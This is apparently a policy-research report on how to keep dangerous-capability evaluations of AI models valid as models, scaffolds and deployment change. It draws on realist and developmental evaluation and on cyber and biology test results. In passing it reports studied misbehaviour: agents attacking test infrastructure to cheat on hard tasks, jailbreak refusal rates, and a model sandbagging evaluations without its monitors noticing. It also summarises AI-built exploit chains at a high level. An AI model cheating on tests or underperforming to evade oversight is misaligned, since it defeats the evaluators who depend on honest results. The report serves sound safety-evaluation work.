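# Designing dangerous-capability evaluations that stay valid as models and their use change

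## What these evaluations decide and why their results expire

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or helping someone with little training make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on new models before release, and several governments have set up institutes that run them too. Companies use the results in deciding what protections a model needs before the public can use it or, at the highest levels of danger, before development can continue. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for these decisions, counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

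Evaluators of biological risk do not carry out biological attacks, so they have to measure something that stands in for the risk, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its guide to these evaluations. They might ask a model about virology protocols, or run an "uplift study", which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. For cyberattacks, a common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A more extensive test uses a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks from start to finish.

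### How they differ from other tests

Dangerous-capability evaluations often borrow ordinary AI benchmarks but have a different aim. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarking as a way to compare systems under constant test conditions, so that any difference in scores comes from the systems themselves. Safety evaluations tend to look for extremes, because their users want assurance about the worst a system could do.

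Someone worried about cyberattacks cares about the best performance a user can get from a model with a lot of effort, whereas someone buying a coding assistant cares about its typical performance. So evaluators of dangerous capabilities work on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform its best on a test. They try better prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, or give it a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it act, for example by running tools, storing notes and retrying. OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what users might eventually get the model to do.

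A model's ability is also different from its inclination, and both are different from the strength of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the testing of GPT-6 Astra, reports results on all three. On ability, Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at turning software flaws into working attacks. To test inclination, OpenAI drew on an incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. It gave the models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Without OpenAI's production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

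So Astra is the more dangerous tool and, on these tests, the better-behaved one. The paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that showing a system can complete a task tells us little about when it will attempt it. A good result on behaviour also cannot cancel a worrying result on ability, because a model with no inclination to attack anyone can still be very useful to a criminal who gets past its refusals.

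### From a score to a release

Company safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of capability, called a capability threshold, the company will have stated protections in place before going further. OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. This approach is attractive because a company can state in advance what it will do when tests find a dangerous capability, without having to predict when that will happen.

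Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached the real threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior employees, reads it and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or needs closer study by human experts. If the model has crossed it, the group reviews a second report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

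Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. One test was ExploitBench, a set of real vulnerabilities in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in a web browser. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100%. That score alone supports only the claim that Astra could write working attacks for these already known flaws. They may also have appeared in its training data, a problem evaluators call contamination. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

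This strengthened the claim but still fell short of the threshold. To count as Critical in cybersecurity, a model must be able either to find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. So experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it chained attacks together to escape the sandbox and run commands on the underlying machine. In the operating system, it went from an account with no privileges to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

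The conclusion brought new requirements, so OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it trained the model to refuse more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3. Most users got a version with tight limits on cyber work, and OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers the advanced capabilities first.

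At least one step in this chain requires judgement. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but the expert assessments described in *Path to Astra* involved one browser and one operating system. Outside evidence supported the same conclusion but didn't settle it. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the average success rate on its simulated end-to-end attacks rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra, but that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest tier of another of its tests. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, but a company could use the same discretion to choose the less cautious one.

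### What changes after the test

Evaluators always test a model as part of a system, which also includes its scaffold, tools, computing budget and safeguards, as configured for the test. This is called the system under test, and the 100% score credited to "Astra" is a result for that whole system. The scores that OpenAI published for the newer vulnerabilities, for instance, reflect the access it gives through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, while ordinary customers get a weaker system.

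*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a given system. An accurate result can still mislead people later if the model, the software around it, or the world in which people use it has changed.

Evaluation results can expire when a model changes, even if its name stays the same. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would take a human an estimated 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower. Within about two months those results were out of date, because the institute had received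 a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved at a different point in its development. This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes part of a public argument about the model to confusion between checkpoints. Some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than its rival GPT-5.5 had been looking at tests of an early checkpoint, and they were right about that checkpoint.

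**The scaffold and tools.** An unchanged model can also do more when the setup around it changes. The AI Security Institute limits each attempt at its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest of these tasks under that limit, but solved it every time once the institute removed the limit. A new product can have a similar effect. On September 29, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card, the document that reports its safety testing, to cover "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Such an agent may use the same model as the system originally tested, but it is a different system, and the difference may not be small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studied safety benchmarks rather than tests of dangerous capabilities,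 found that measured safety could differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test format.

**Users, access and surroundings.** Suppose a company tests a model that it runs on its own computers, where it monitors use, and finds the risk acceptable. A year later it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download them. The scores in the old report are still accurate, but outsiders can now retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and nobody is monitoring them. OpenAI lists the release of weights among the changes that can make an existing report inapplicable. The surroundings can also change without the developer doing anything. Other people may release better agent software, which the AI Security Institute gives as a reason to test again. Freely available models may also catch up, so that a given model adds less to what an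 attacker could already do. In biology, OpenAI handles this by measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021, which at least keeps the baseline fixed.

### What a score supports

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score, so the same result can support one claim well and another poorly. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, and the AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a foothold inside. The institute declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because the range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm.

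Failures need the same care. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the institute warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when testers told it to underperform in evaluations, could do so without its monitors noticing. Some problems may not show up in any test before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of agents that rely on outdated information.

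An expired result is still a correct record of what one system did on one day, but it no longer supports a conclusion about the system that people are using now.

### Holding still and keeping up

The obvious remedy is to keep changing the tests as the systems change. Unfortunately this causes problems of its own.

Keeping a test fixed lets evaluators compare models over time. The AI Security Institute keeps its 2.5-million-token limit and simple scaffold for this reason, which allowed it to estimate in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. The institute acknowledges that the limit understates what current models can do, but without it, the models succeed so often that the measure no longer works. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. The test gives a clear trend but can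 barely measure the newest models, which are the ones governments most need to know about.

Revising evaluations freely creates the opposite problem. When Epoch AI gathered public results on cyber capabilities, it found that OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores for o3 and earlier models came from the original setup, while those for GPT-5 and later models came from a reworked one. The rework may have made the tasks easier or harder, so nobody can tell from those scores how much of the change between the two groups came from the models. OpenAI avoided this with the newer V8 vulnerabilities by running both Astra and Sol on them.

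A worse problem than muddle is that the people who revise a test often have a stake in the result, which can bias their revisions even if they are honest. Every test has flaws, and a company has much more reason to look for them when its model has crossed an expensive threshold than when it has stayed below. If only the unwelcome results get corrected, the standard drifts in the company's favor, even when each correction is reasonable.

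Goalpost moving means changing a standard after seeing a result, in a way that changes the verdict, without a reason that would have held beforehand. OpenAI added a new test after seeing a perfect score on ExploitBench, but this was not goalpost moving, because contamination would have been a good reason whatever the score, and the new test strengthened the finding against Astra. OpenAI's changes to its framework are harder to judge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra had come near the Critical threshold. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. That counts in the company's favour, but announcing that rules will change does not show that the particular changes are justified. To judge that,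 an outsider would need to see the old rule, the new rule, the reason for the change and what the company knew when it made the change.

### The order of the work

A developer or regulator therefore needs an evaluation regime, meaning the tests together with rules for when to run them, how to read them, how to change them and who checks. People who evaluate social programmes have long had to study things that keep changing, so this report starts with two of their traditions, developmental and realist evaluation. It then covers how to define exactly what a test is supposed to show, specify the system under test and draw out its best performance. The next sections cover rules for testing again, methods for linking old tests to new ones, and checks that a score still measures the capability. The rules that turn results into decisions have to be set before the results come in, with an honest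 way of amending them, and the companies' record of revising their own thresholds is the best evidence of how well such rules survive. In light of that record, the last sections cover who should run the evaluations, who should check them, and how much even a well-built regime can establish.

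## What developmental and realist evaluation offer

Social programmes, such as job training schemes and health campaigns, often change while evaluators are studying them. Developmental evaluators change their questions and measures as the programme changes. Realist evaluators try to find out why a programme has its effects, so that some of what they learn is still useful when the programme changes or moves elsewhere.

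### Patton's challenge to standard practice

A standard evaluation has two stages. In the formative stage, evaluators help staff improve the programme. In the summative stage, they judge how well it works, often so that a funder can decide whether to keep paying for it. Staff have to stop changing the programme before the summative stage, because otherwise nobody could tell which version had produced the results.

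Michael Quinn Patton, an American evaluator, had a five-year contract of this kind with a programme that trained community leaders in rural Minnesota. In *Developmental evaluation* (2011), he recalls telling the staff halfway through that they could make no more improvements. They refused to stop because immigrants were moving into the area, the internet was creating new problems for local leaders, and different communities needed different things from the course. Patton asked the director when he wanted the summative evaluation, and the director said "Never". When pressed for an alternative, Patton suggested "developmental evaluation", a term he had just made up.

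Patton and two colleagues joined the team that designed the course and worked with it for more than six years. They changed their methods every year, using surveys, interviews, field observation and cost analysis, because the questions kept changing. They never did a summative evaluation or wrote a final report. The foundation behind the programme still had to set budgets, so the evaluators gave its board a record of the changes and their results.

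Patton first wrote about developmental evaluation in 1994, when he argued that it challenged the usual purpose, object and timeline of an evaluation. He wanted evaluators to help people learn and invent, rather than check whether a programme had met its goals or help it prepare for that check. Evaluators also usually assumed a fixed programme and a set period of study, but Patton was working with programmes whose goals emerged along the way and whose work followed no outside deadline.

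The work runs in a cycle. Evaluators observe what the programme is doing, including unintended side effects, and interpret the findings with the staff. The team adapts the programme, and the evaluators adapt their questions and measures to match. Then they record what they changed and why, and start again. In Minnesota, for example, several groups from the same town eventually took the course, and the team had to work out how to connect them.

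If evaluators skip the recording, they may confuse a change in the programme with a change in how they measure it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) gives an example from an AI agent in use at a company. The agent had improved, but the mix of people reviewing its work hid this until the researchers adjusted for it. Its performance also changed when the company had recorded no new release, so anyone who relied on the release history to decide whether old results still held would have been wrong.

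Patton would keep summative evaluation. He also recommends developmental evaluation as a preliminary step, in which a team works on a new idea until it is stable enough for formative and then summative evaluation.

### Pawson and Tilley on why programmes work

Suppose a school opens a breakfast club and its pupils start doing better in class. In *Realist Evaluation* (2004), Pawson and Tilley list many ways this could happen. Breakfast might help hungry children concentrate. The club might also attract children who would otherwise skip school, or give teachers time to deal with problems before lessons. It could even do harm, if poorly supervised children spend the time planning trouble. Another school that wants to copy the club needs to know which of these happened, but it can't tell from the better results alone.

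Pawson and Tilley argue that a programme's effects come from what people do with the resources it offers, not from the programme itself. Most social programmes are more like advice to brush twice a day, which helps only the people who notice it, believe it and remember it, than like fluoride in the water supply, which acts on everyone who drinks the water.

A programme's mechanism is the process by which people respond to what it offers. Its context is the set of conditions that determine whether that mechanism operates. A prison education course, for instance, may give someone the skills for an honest job, but that person still needs a stable home and an employer willing to hire a former prisoner. A context-mechanism-outcome statement is a testable claim that a given mechanism produces a given outcome in a given context.

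Since contexts differ, realists expect a programme to have different effects on different people, and they look for the pattern. Pawson and Tilley take an example from a study by Duguid of a higher education course in Canadian prisons. Duguid compared the share of men who stayed out of prison after release with the share that their histories would have predicted. These are the figures for men with serious convictions who came from broken homes and had dropped out of school:

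| Age on admission | Predicted rehabilitation rate (%) | Actual rehabilitation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 43 | 69 |
| 22–25 | 43 | 41 |
| 26–30 | 40 | 41 |
| 31–35 | 40 | 57 |
| 36 and over | 47 | 89 |

An average across all ages would have shown a gain and hidden the fact that men between 22 and 30 hardly benefited.

Realists choose between explanations by looking for evidence that would differ depending on which one is true. Suppose car crime falls after a car park installs cameras. The cameras may have helped the police catch thieves, or they may have scared thieves away. The evaluator can count the arrests that resulted from the footage and work out how much of the fall they explain. The cameras may also have made the car park more popular, so that customers coming and going put thieves off. If so, there should be less crime when many people are arriving and leaving than when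 the car park is full but quiet.

A programme theory is a set of such claims about how a programme should work. Evaluators write a first version from documents, earlier research and interviews with designers and staff. They then collect data on each part, compare groups within the programme, and revise the theory where it fails to explain the results.

BetterEvaluation's online guide *Realist evaluation* describes a study of hospitals in Ghana in which each round of research made the theory more specific about who responds to what. The researchers' first theory was that managers who delegated decisions, shared information and offered secure jobs would win their staff's commitment and trust, given competent leaders and adequate resources. They revised it after studying a hospital that was performing well, where staff who felt supported by the organisation gave something back, for example by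 working late, even though the managers had little control over pay or hiring. When they tested the revised theory in other hospitals, they again found that staff gave something back in return for support, but for maintenance and administrative workers, support from an immediate supervisor could replace support from the organisation.

### A programme that changed during its evaluation

Greenhalgh, Humphrey and colleagues (2009) spent three years following an attempt to modernise stroke, kidney and sexual health services in inner London. The project involved four large health care organisations, and a charitable donation of about $21 million paid for it. The researchers observed people at work, interviewed them and read the documents they produced.

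In that time, projects led to subprojects, fed into one another and evolved, and the programme shifted from its original goals. If the researchers had checked progress only against the initial milestones, they would have missed much of what the teams were doing.

The researchers gave the teams running feedback on specific activities, much as a developmental evaluator would. They also analysed more abstractly what worked, for whom and under what circumstances, and identified six broad mechanisms behind the changes: integrating services across providers, finding and using evidence, involving patients in the modernisation, supporting self-care, developing the workforce and extending the range of services. Teams went about each of these very differently, with varying success, and the researchers looked for features of context and mechanism that explained why.

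They concluded that realist evaluation can show how particular preconditions make particular outcomes more likely, even when a programme changes during the study, but that it cannot produce predictive guidance or a simple recipe for success. A manager planning something similar in another city could learn from the study what to watch for, but not whether the plan would succeed.

The researchers were also advising the teams whose results they were trying to explain, so their advice may have contributed to those results. Nobody could rerun the three years without it to measure its effect. Pawson co-wrote the study, so it isn't an independent test of his method.

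### Objections and replies

Developmental evaluation can weaken an evaluator's independence, because someone who has spent years helping to shape a programme has reasons to think well of it. Midge Smith, who edited the journal issue in which Patton first proposed the approach, noted that the evaluator's new role was already controversial. Critics can point to Patton's own statement in 1994 that he enjoyed working with "imaginative and committed people whose values I respect", since enjoying that work doesn't make someone a good judge of the programme.

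Patton replies that closeness gets evaluations used. He cites research showing that organisations act on findings when a particular person there cares about the evaluation, and rarely otherwise. He also thinks the evaluator's job includes "reality testing", or making enthusiasts face evidence that something isn't working. This is a good argument for having such a person on the team, but it doesn't show that the same person should decide whether the programme has succeeded. Even in Minnesota, the board made the funding decisions. An AI testing regime could divide the work the same way, with insiders helping to develop tests and someone more independent judging the results.

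Realist evaluators don't always agree on what "mechanism" and "context" mean. Marchal and colleagues reviewed realist studies of health systems in 2012 and found different understandings of both terms, according to TASO's *Realist evaluation*, a briefing for people who evaluate university access programmes. Astbury and Leeuw (2010) had already noted "lingering confusion" about mechanisms among evaluators who agreed that mechanisms were important.

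The London study has this problem too. Pawson and Tilley say a mechanism is how part of a programme brings about change, and warn against using the word for the part itself. But "developing the workforce" and "extending the range of services" sound a lot like parts of a programme.

BetterEvaluation tries to clear this up by defining mechanisms as the social or psychological drivers of people's reasoning, and contexts as the circumstances that influence this reasoning and allow it to have effects. But in its example of a parenting course, beliefs about the roles of mothers and fathers are part of the mechanism in one paragraph and part of the context in the next. It may be better to worry less about the labels. Evaluators can test any statement that specifies which condition to vary and what should happen as a result, wherever they draw the line between mechanism and context.

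A more serious problem is that a clever evaluator can find a mechanism to explain almost any result after the fact. Duguid suggested that the course sheltered the youngest prisoners from the prison's macho culture, that older men saw it as a last chance, and that men in their twenties were too attached to their status as criminals to benefit. These explanations are plausible, but someone could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Pawson and Tilley do describe them as hypotheses in development, and Duguid went on to refine them with more comparisons and interviews.

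Another of their examples is harder to defend. Police in Charlotte, in the United States, wanted to stop thieves taking appliances from newly built houses, so they asked builders not to install plug-in appliances until someone had moved in. Thefts of these appliances fell from 4.0 to 1.6 per 100 houses among the 12 builders who took part, and from 4.1 to 1.8 among the 47 who didn't. An experimenter might conclude that the measure had no effect, but Pawson and Tilley report that the benefits spread because thieves came to expect less from all the building sites in the area. They could be right, since thefts rose slightly in the city's other police districts. But evaluators who count an equal improvement in the comparison group as a success need to have predicted it beforehand.

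Realists reply that evaluators should write down their theory before collecting data, then test the revised version somewhere new, as the researchers in Ghana did. BetterEvaluation says that evaluators should ideally state the mechanisms, contexts and outcomes at the design stage, but it still describes the results as plausible explanations formed after the event. Bonell and colleagues suggest a better solution, which is to state a mechanism in advance and then test it with an experiment. They agree with realists that evaluators should ask how, why and for whom something works, but dispute the realists' rejection of experiments. Testing a mechanism this way is often difficult with a social programme, but much easier with an AI model.

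### The closest work on AI

Little published work connects these traditions to dangerous-capability testing. The closest article in an evaluation journal is *Beyond technical adequacy* (*Evaluation*, 2025). It argues that traditional technical measures can't adequately capture AI systems' effects on organisations and society, and proposes a framework based on a mentorship scheme for responsible AI. *Scaling Responsible AI Solutions* (2024), from the Global Partnership on AI, reports on that scheme. Expert mentors worked with teams developing AI systems, which is very different from testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

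*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) draws directly on realist evaluation. It describes a forum that is setting up trials in which large panels of people use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks, while an automated script puts the same systems through the same scenarios. Comparing the two should show how a system's capabilities under controlled conditions differ from what happens when people use it. Uplift studies address a similar question about attackers, but the forum is interested in areas such as education, media and consumer services.

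Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) argue in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* that organisations should write down what matters to them, how the system might affect it, and what they are assuming before they choose metrics. This is much like writing a programme theory, although the aim is to help an organisation decide whether to adopt a tool. If a system ranks job applicants, for example, busy recruiters might simply favour whoever is at the top of the list, which tests of the model alone would never reveal.

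Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) make the best general case for changing tests over time in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They say a science needs theories that make testable predictions, instruments that give consistent results, and measures that improve. When early thermometers disagreed, people learned to build better ones and learned more about temperature in the process. In car safety, the industry first concentrated on drivers' mistakes, then on how well cars protected the people inside, and European rules later took account of pedestrians and cyclists. So people can have good reasons to revise a standard, including reasons that come from the results.

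Weidinger and colleagues also want evaluators to use what happens after release to correct the tests they run before it. For example, if users keep misapplying working code that an AI has written, evaluators should start testing whether the code is easy to understand. But this depends on having real outcomes to learn from. Car safety researchers had plenty of crashes to study. Dangerous-capability testing is meant to prevent the outcome that would show whether the tests were right, so evaluators have to rely on simulations and smaller incidents.

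### What carries over to dangerous-capability tests

Applying developmental and realist evaluation to dangerous-capability tests means extrapolating from other fields. The biggest difference from those fields is that evaluators can run a model many times, while a social programme happens once.

Patton's case for giving up the summative stage is weaker for AI models, because a developer can keep one copy of a model unchanged for testing and continue to work on another. The staff in Minnesota had to choose between freezing their programme and improving it because they had only one. Companies can also compare models during normal use. *From More to Better* (2026) describes "shadow evaluations", which run a new model and the current one on the same live inputs but show users only the current model's answers.

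Unlike the researchers in London, evaluators can also test explanations by changing one thing and running the model again, as the AI Security Institute did when it lifted its token limit for GPT-5.5.

Still, evaluators can't repeat everything. A model may give different answers to the same question, so a single rerun is weak evidence. People who have taken part in an uplift study can't come to the task fresh a second time. People who want to misuse a model will study its safeguards, so a test of those safeguards can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. Pawson and Tilley mention a similar case, in which young people worked out how a town's security cameras operated and then staged fights in front of them to waste police time.

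The developmental cycle carries over well to inventing new tests. Evaluators who work closely with developers can notice a new ability early, try out ways to measure it, and fix the test before anyone relies on the score. They also need to keep good records. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a study of small randomised trials in school science, recommends documenting each version of the system and keeping a core set of outcomes the same, so that results for old versions remain useful when a new one arrives. The same advice makes sense for evaluating dangerous capabilities.

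Realist evaluation offers the practice of writing down why a result should occur and what else might explain it. This is especially useful when a model fails, because the model may have lacked the ability, had poor tools, or refused to try, and each explanation calls for a different follow-up test.

Some parts of developmental and realist evaluation don't suit dangerous-capability tests. Patton set aside accountability to outsiders in favour of learning, but accountability is a large part of why governments and the public want these tests. Pawson and Tilley reject pass/fail verdicts, and their answer to an official who wants findings before the next spending round is "Sorry, not in all honesty". But a company about to release a model has to decide on whatever evidence it has.

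The idea of a mechanism also needs some adjustment, because for Pawson and Tilley, mechanisms work through human reasoning. This suits a person who uses a model's advice to make a weapon, since the result depends on whether that person understands the advice, trusts it and can act on it. But when a model breaks into a network by itself, evaluators have to look for the mechanism in the steps the model takes and the tools it uses.

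## Stating the claim as context, mechanism and outcome

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra answered 56% of a set of difficult virology questions correctly, while virology experts averaged 22%. This shows that the model is good at answering virology questions. Claims that Astra would help a beginner in a laboratory, or that it has made a biological attack more likely, need evidence about beginners, laboratories and attackers. Evaluators can avoid confusing these claims by writing down what they want to establish before they choose any tasks.

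The context-mechanism-outcome statement from realist evaluation is a good format for stating the claim, and companies already write parts of one. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if it can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, and it pairs each threshold with the harm it has in mind. It publishes much less about the steps between the threshold and the harm.

### Writing the claim

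Suppose an evaluator is worried that criminals might use a model to attack a hospital's computers. There are five things to write down.

1. **The actor and the surroundings.** A small gang with ordinary computing skills is a different context from an intelligence service, even if both attack the same hospital. The evaluator should also describe the hospital's defences and the gang's access to the model.
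2. **What the model would contribute.** Perhaps it would find a way into the network that the gang could not have found alone. If the gang could easily buy the same help from other criminals, the model adds little.
3. **The harmful outcome.** "A cyberattack" is too vague. "The gang locks the patient records and the hospital cancels operations for a week" is something people could recognise if it happened.
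4. **Rival explanations.** If the model breaks into a simulated hospital, it may have had a hint from the instructions, or the testers may have left out a defence that real hospitals have. If it fails, it may have lacked a tool or refused to try.
5. **What would count against the claim.** The evaluator should decide this before seeing any results.

The claim then determines what kind of test to run. Testing a model that gives advice requires people who try to follow it, while testing a model that does the work itself requires a realistic target.

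The fifth item is the hardest, because a failed test counts against a claim only if the harm depends on the ability that the test measures. In one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold in biology, a model has to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function, given the measurements for about half of the changes. OpenAI argues that this is easier than designing something new, so a model that does badly may well be incapable of the harder task. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60, which OpenAI admits was difficult to set. A high score would have been weaker evidence that Astra could do the harder task, since a model could understand a familiar protein and still be unable to design a dangerous one.

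Evaluators also have to decide how strong a claim they are making. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Strong preliminary results were enough for that claim, and OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Before OpenAI could say that Astra had reached the threshold, which it did on September 1, it needed to see what the model could do to hardened systems.

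### The Critical threshold in cybersecurity

A model reaches this threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first concerns zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| | Zero-day condition | End-to-end condition |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Many hardened, real-world critical systems, with no human intervention | Hardened targets, with a person supplying only a high-level goal |
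| Mechanism | The model finds unknown flaws and writes attacks that exploit them | The model devises a new strategy and carries out every step |
| Outcome | Working exploits of all severity levels | A completed cyberattack |

Neither condition specifies who would use the model or what damage they would do, but OpenAI describes both elsewhere. Its 2025 framework describes people acting alone who cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's infrastructure. The system card adds scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI also considers harm that the model causes without any malicious user, which is a very different context because safeguards that screen users for bad intentions won't help.

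The wording of the zero-day condition has also changed slightly. In 2025 it referred to a "tool-augmented model", but when OpenAI restated it in September 2026, it wrote "the model". The company's summary still mentions "the right tools and access", so the condition probably means the same thing. It would be better to keep the tools in the claim, because an attacker would need them.

To keep to the words "without human intervention", OpenAI let its experts supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but not give it ideas or influence the direction of its research. People who use AI to look for software flaws usually guide it, for example by suggesting where to look or stopping it from following dead ends, and nobody can then tell how much of the success came from the person. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, standard research tools and web access, and could use up to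 64 subagents, or helper agents, at once.

After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version, so Astra might have succeeded only because those protections were missing. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. A failure would have counted against the claim. Astra's attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours.

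These tests are strong evidence for the mechanism in the zero-day condition, and they avoid ExploitBench's contamination problem. They are weaker evidence for the context, because two products are not "many" critical systems. Most organisations that run critical services use browsers and operating systems, but attacking those isn't the same as attacking a power station's control system.

Astra also had the source code, which attackers often lack for commercial software. In SRE-Bench, another test in the system card, models must work out how programs function without it. Astra fully solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. So the lack of source code may not be much of an obstacle, although the test uses 19 privately developed programs rather than hardened products in wide use.

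Irregular tested Astra on a wider range of targets. It set 226 challenges on real software and hardware without planting any flaws. Astra solved 86, and Sol solved 34. Astra found a way to run commands on a server through a widely used database, and a way for a phone app to alter text messages that it had permission only to read. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI therefore has evidence of success against a couple of hardened systems, and Irregular has it for many systems that were not fully hardened. Together, these results make the claim about many hardened systems plausible, but neither OpenAI nor Irregular tested it directly.

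OpenAI reported success against hardened targets, but Irregular found none. They may mean different things by "hardened", or the results may differ because Astra had web access in OpenAI's tests but no public internet access in Irregular's. Rerunning Irregular's hardest challenges with OpenAI's setup would help show which explanation is right.

The expert assessments barely covered the end-to-end condition. To use Astra's browser attack, a criminal would still have to get someone to open a malicious file, then move through the victim's network, avoid detection and do damage. OpenAI didn't need evidence about these steps, because meeting one condition is enough for a Critical rating. Its summary of why Astra is Critical closely follows the zero-day condition.

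Outside testers have provided better evidence on complete attacks. Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios that Irregular uses to simulate such attacks. But it scored 52% on Irregular's separate evasion tests, almost the same as Sol's 51%, so it may be no better than Sol at avoiding a network's defenders.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a harder test from December. Zero Energy is a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones, and the institute didn't plant any route into it. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run without human help, while Sol never did. The test comes close to the mechanism in the end-to-end condition, because the models had to find their own way in. The context was easier than a real attack because the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.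 Thesis9's news article about the test, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), points out that no security team was watching either, and that a setup error gave the newer model a head start.

### A biological claim, tested with people

OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the threshold if it gives them enough help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI thinks their main obstacle is laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge people usually gain through practice. So the mechanism is that the model supplies this knowledge and the novice uses it.

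OpenAI's four automated tests for this threshold ask questions about laboratory problems, so they can show that a model has the knowledge but not that a novice could use it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could use a model's knowledge in a real laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were trying to produce a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with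 the models' safety classifiers off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes the researchers couldn't measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

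Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be easier and planned the trial around success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

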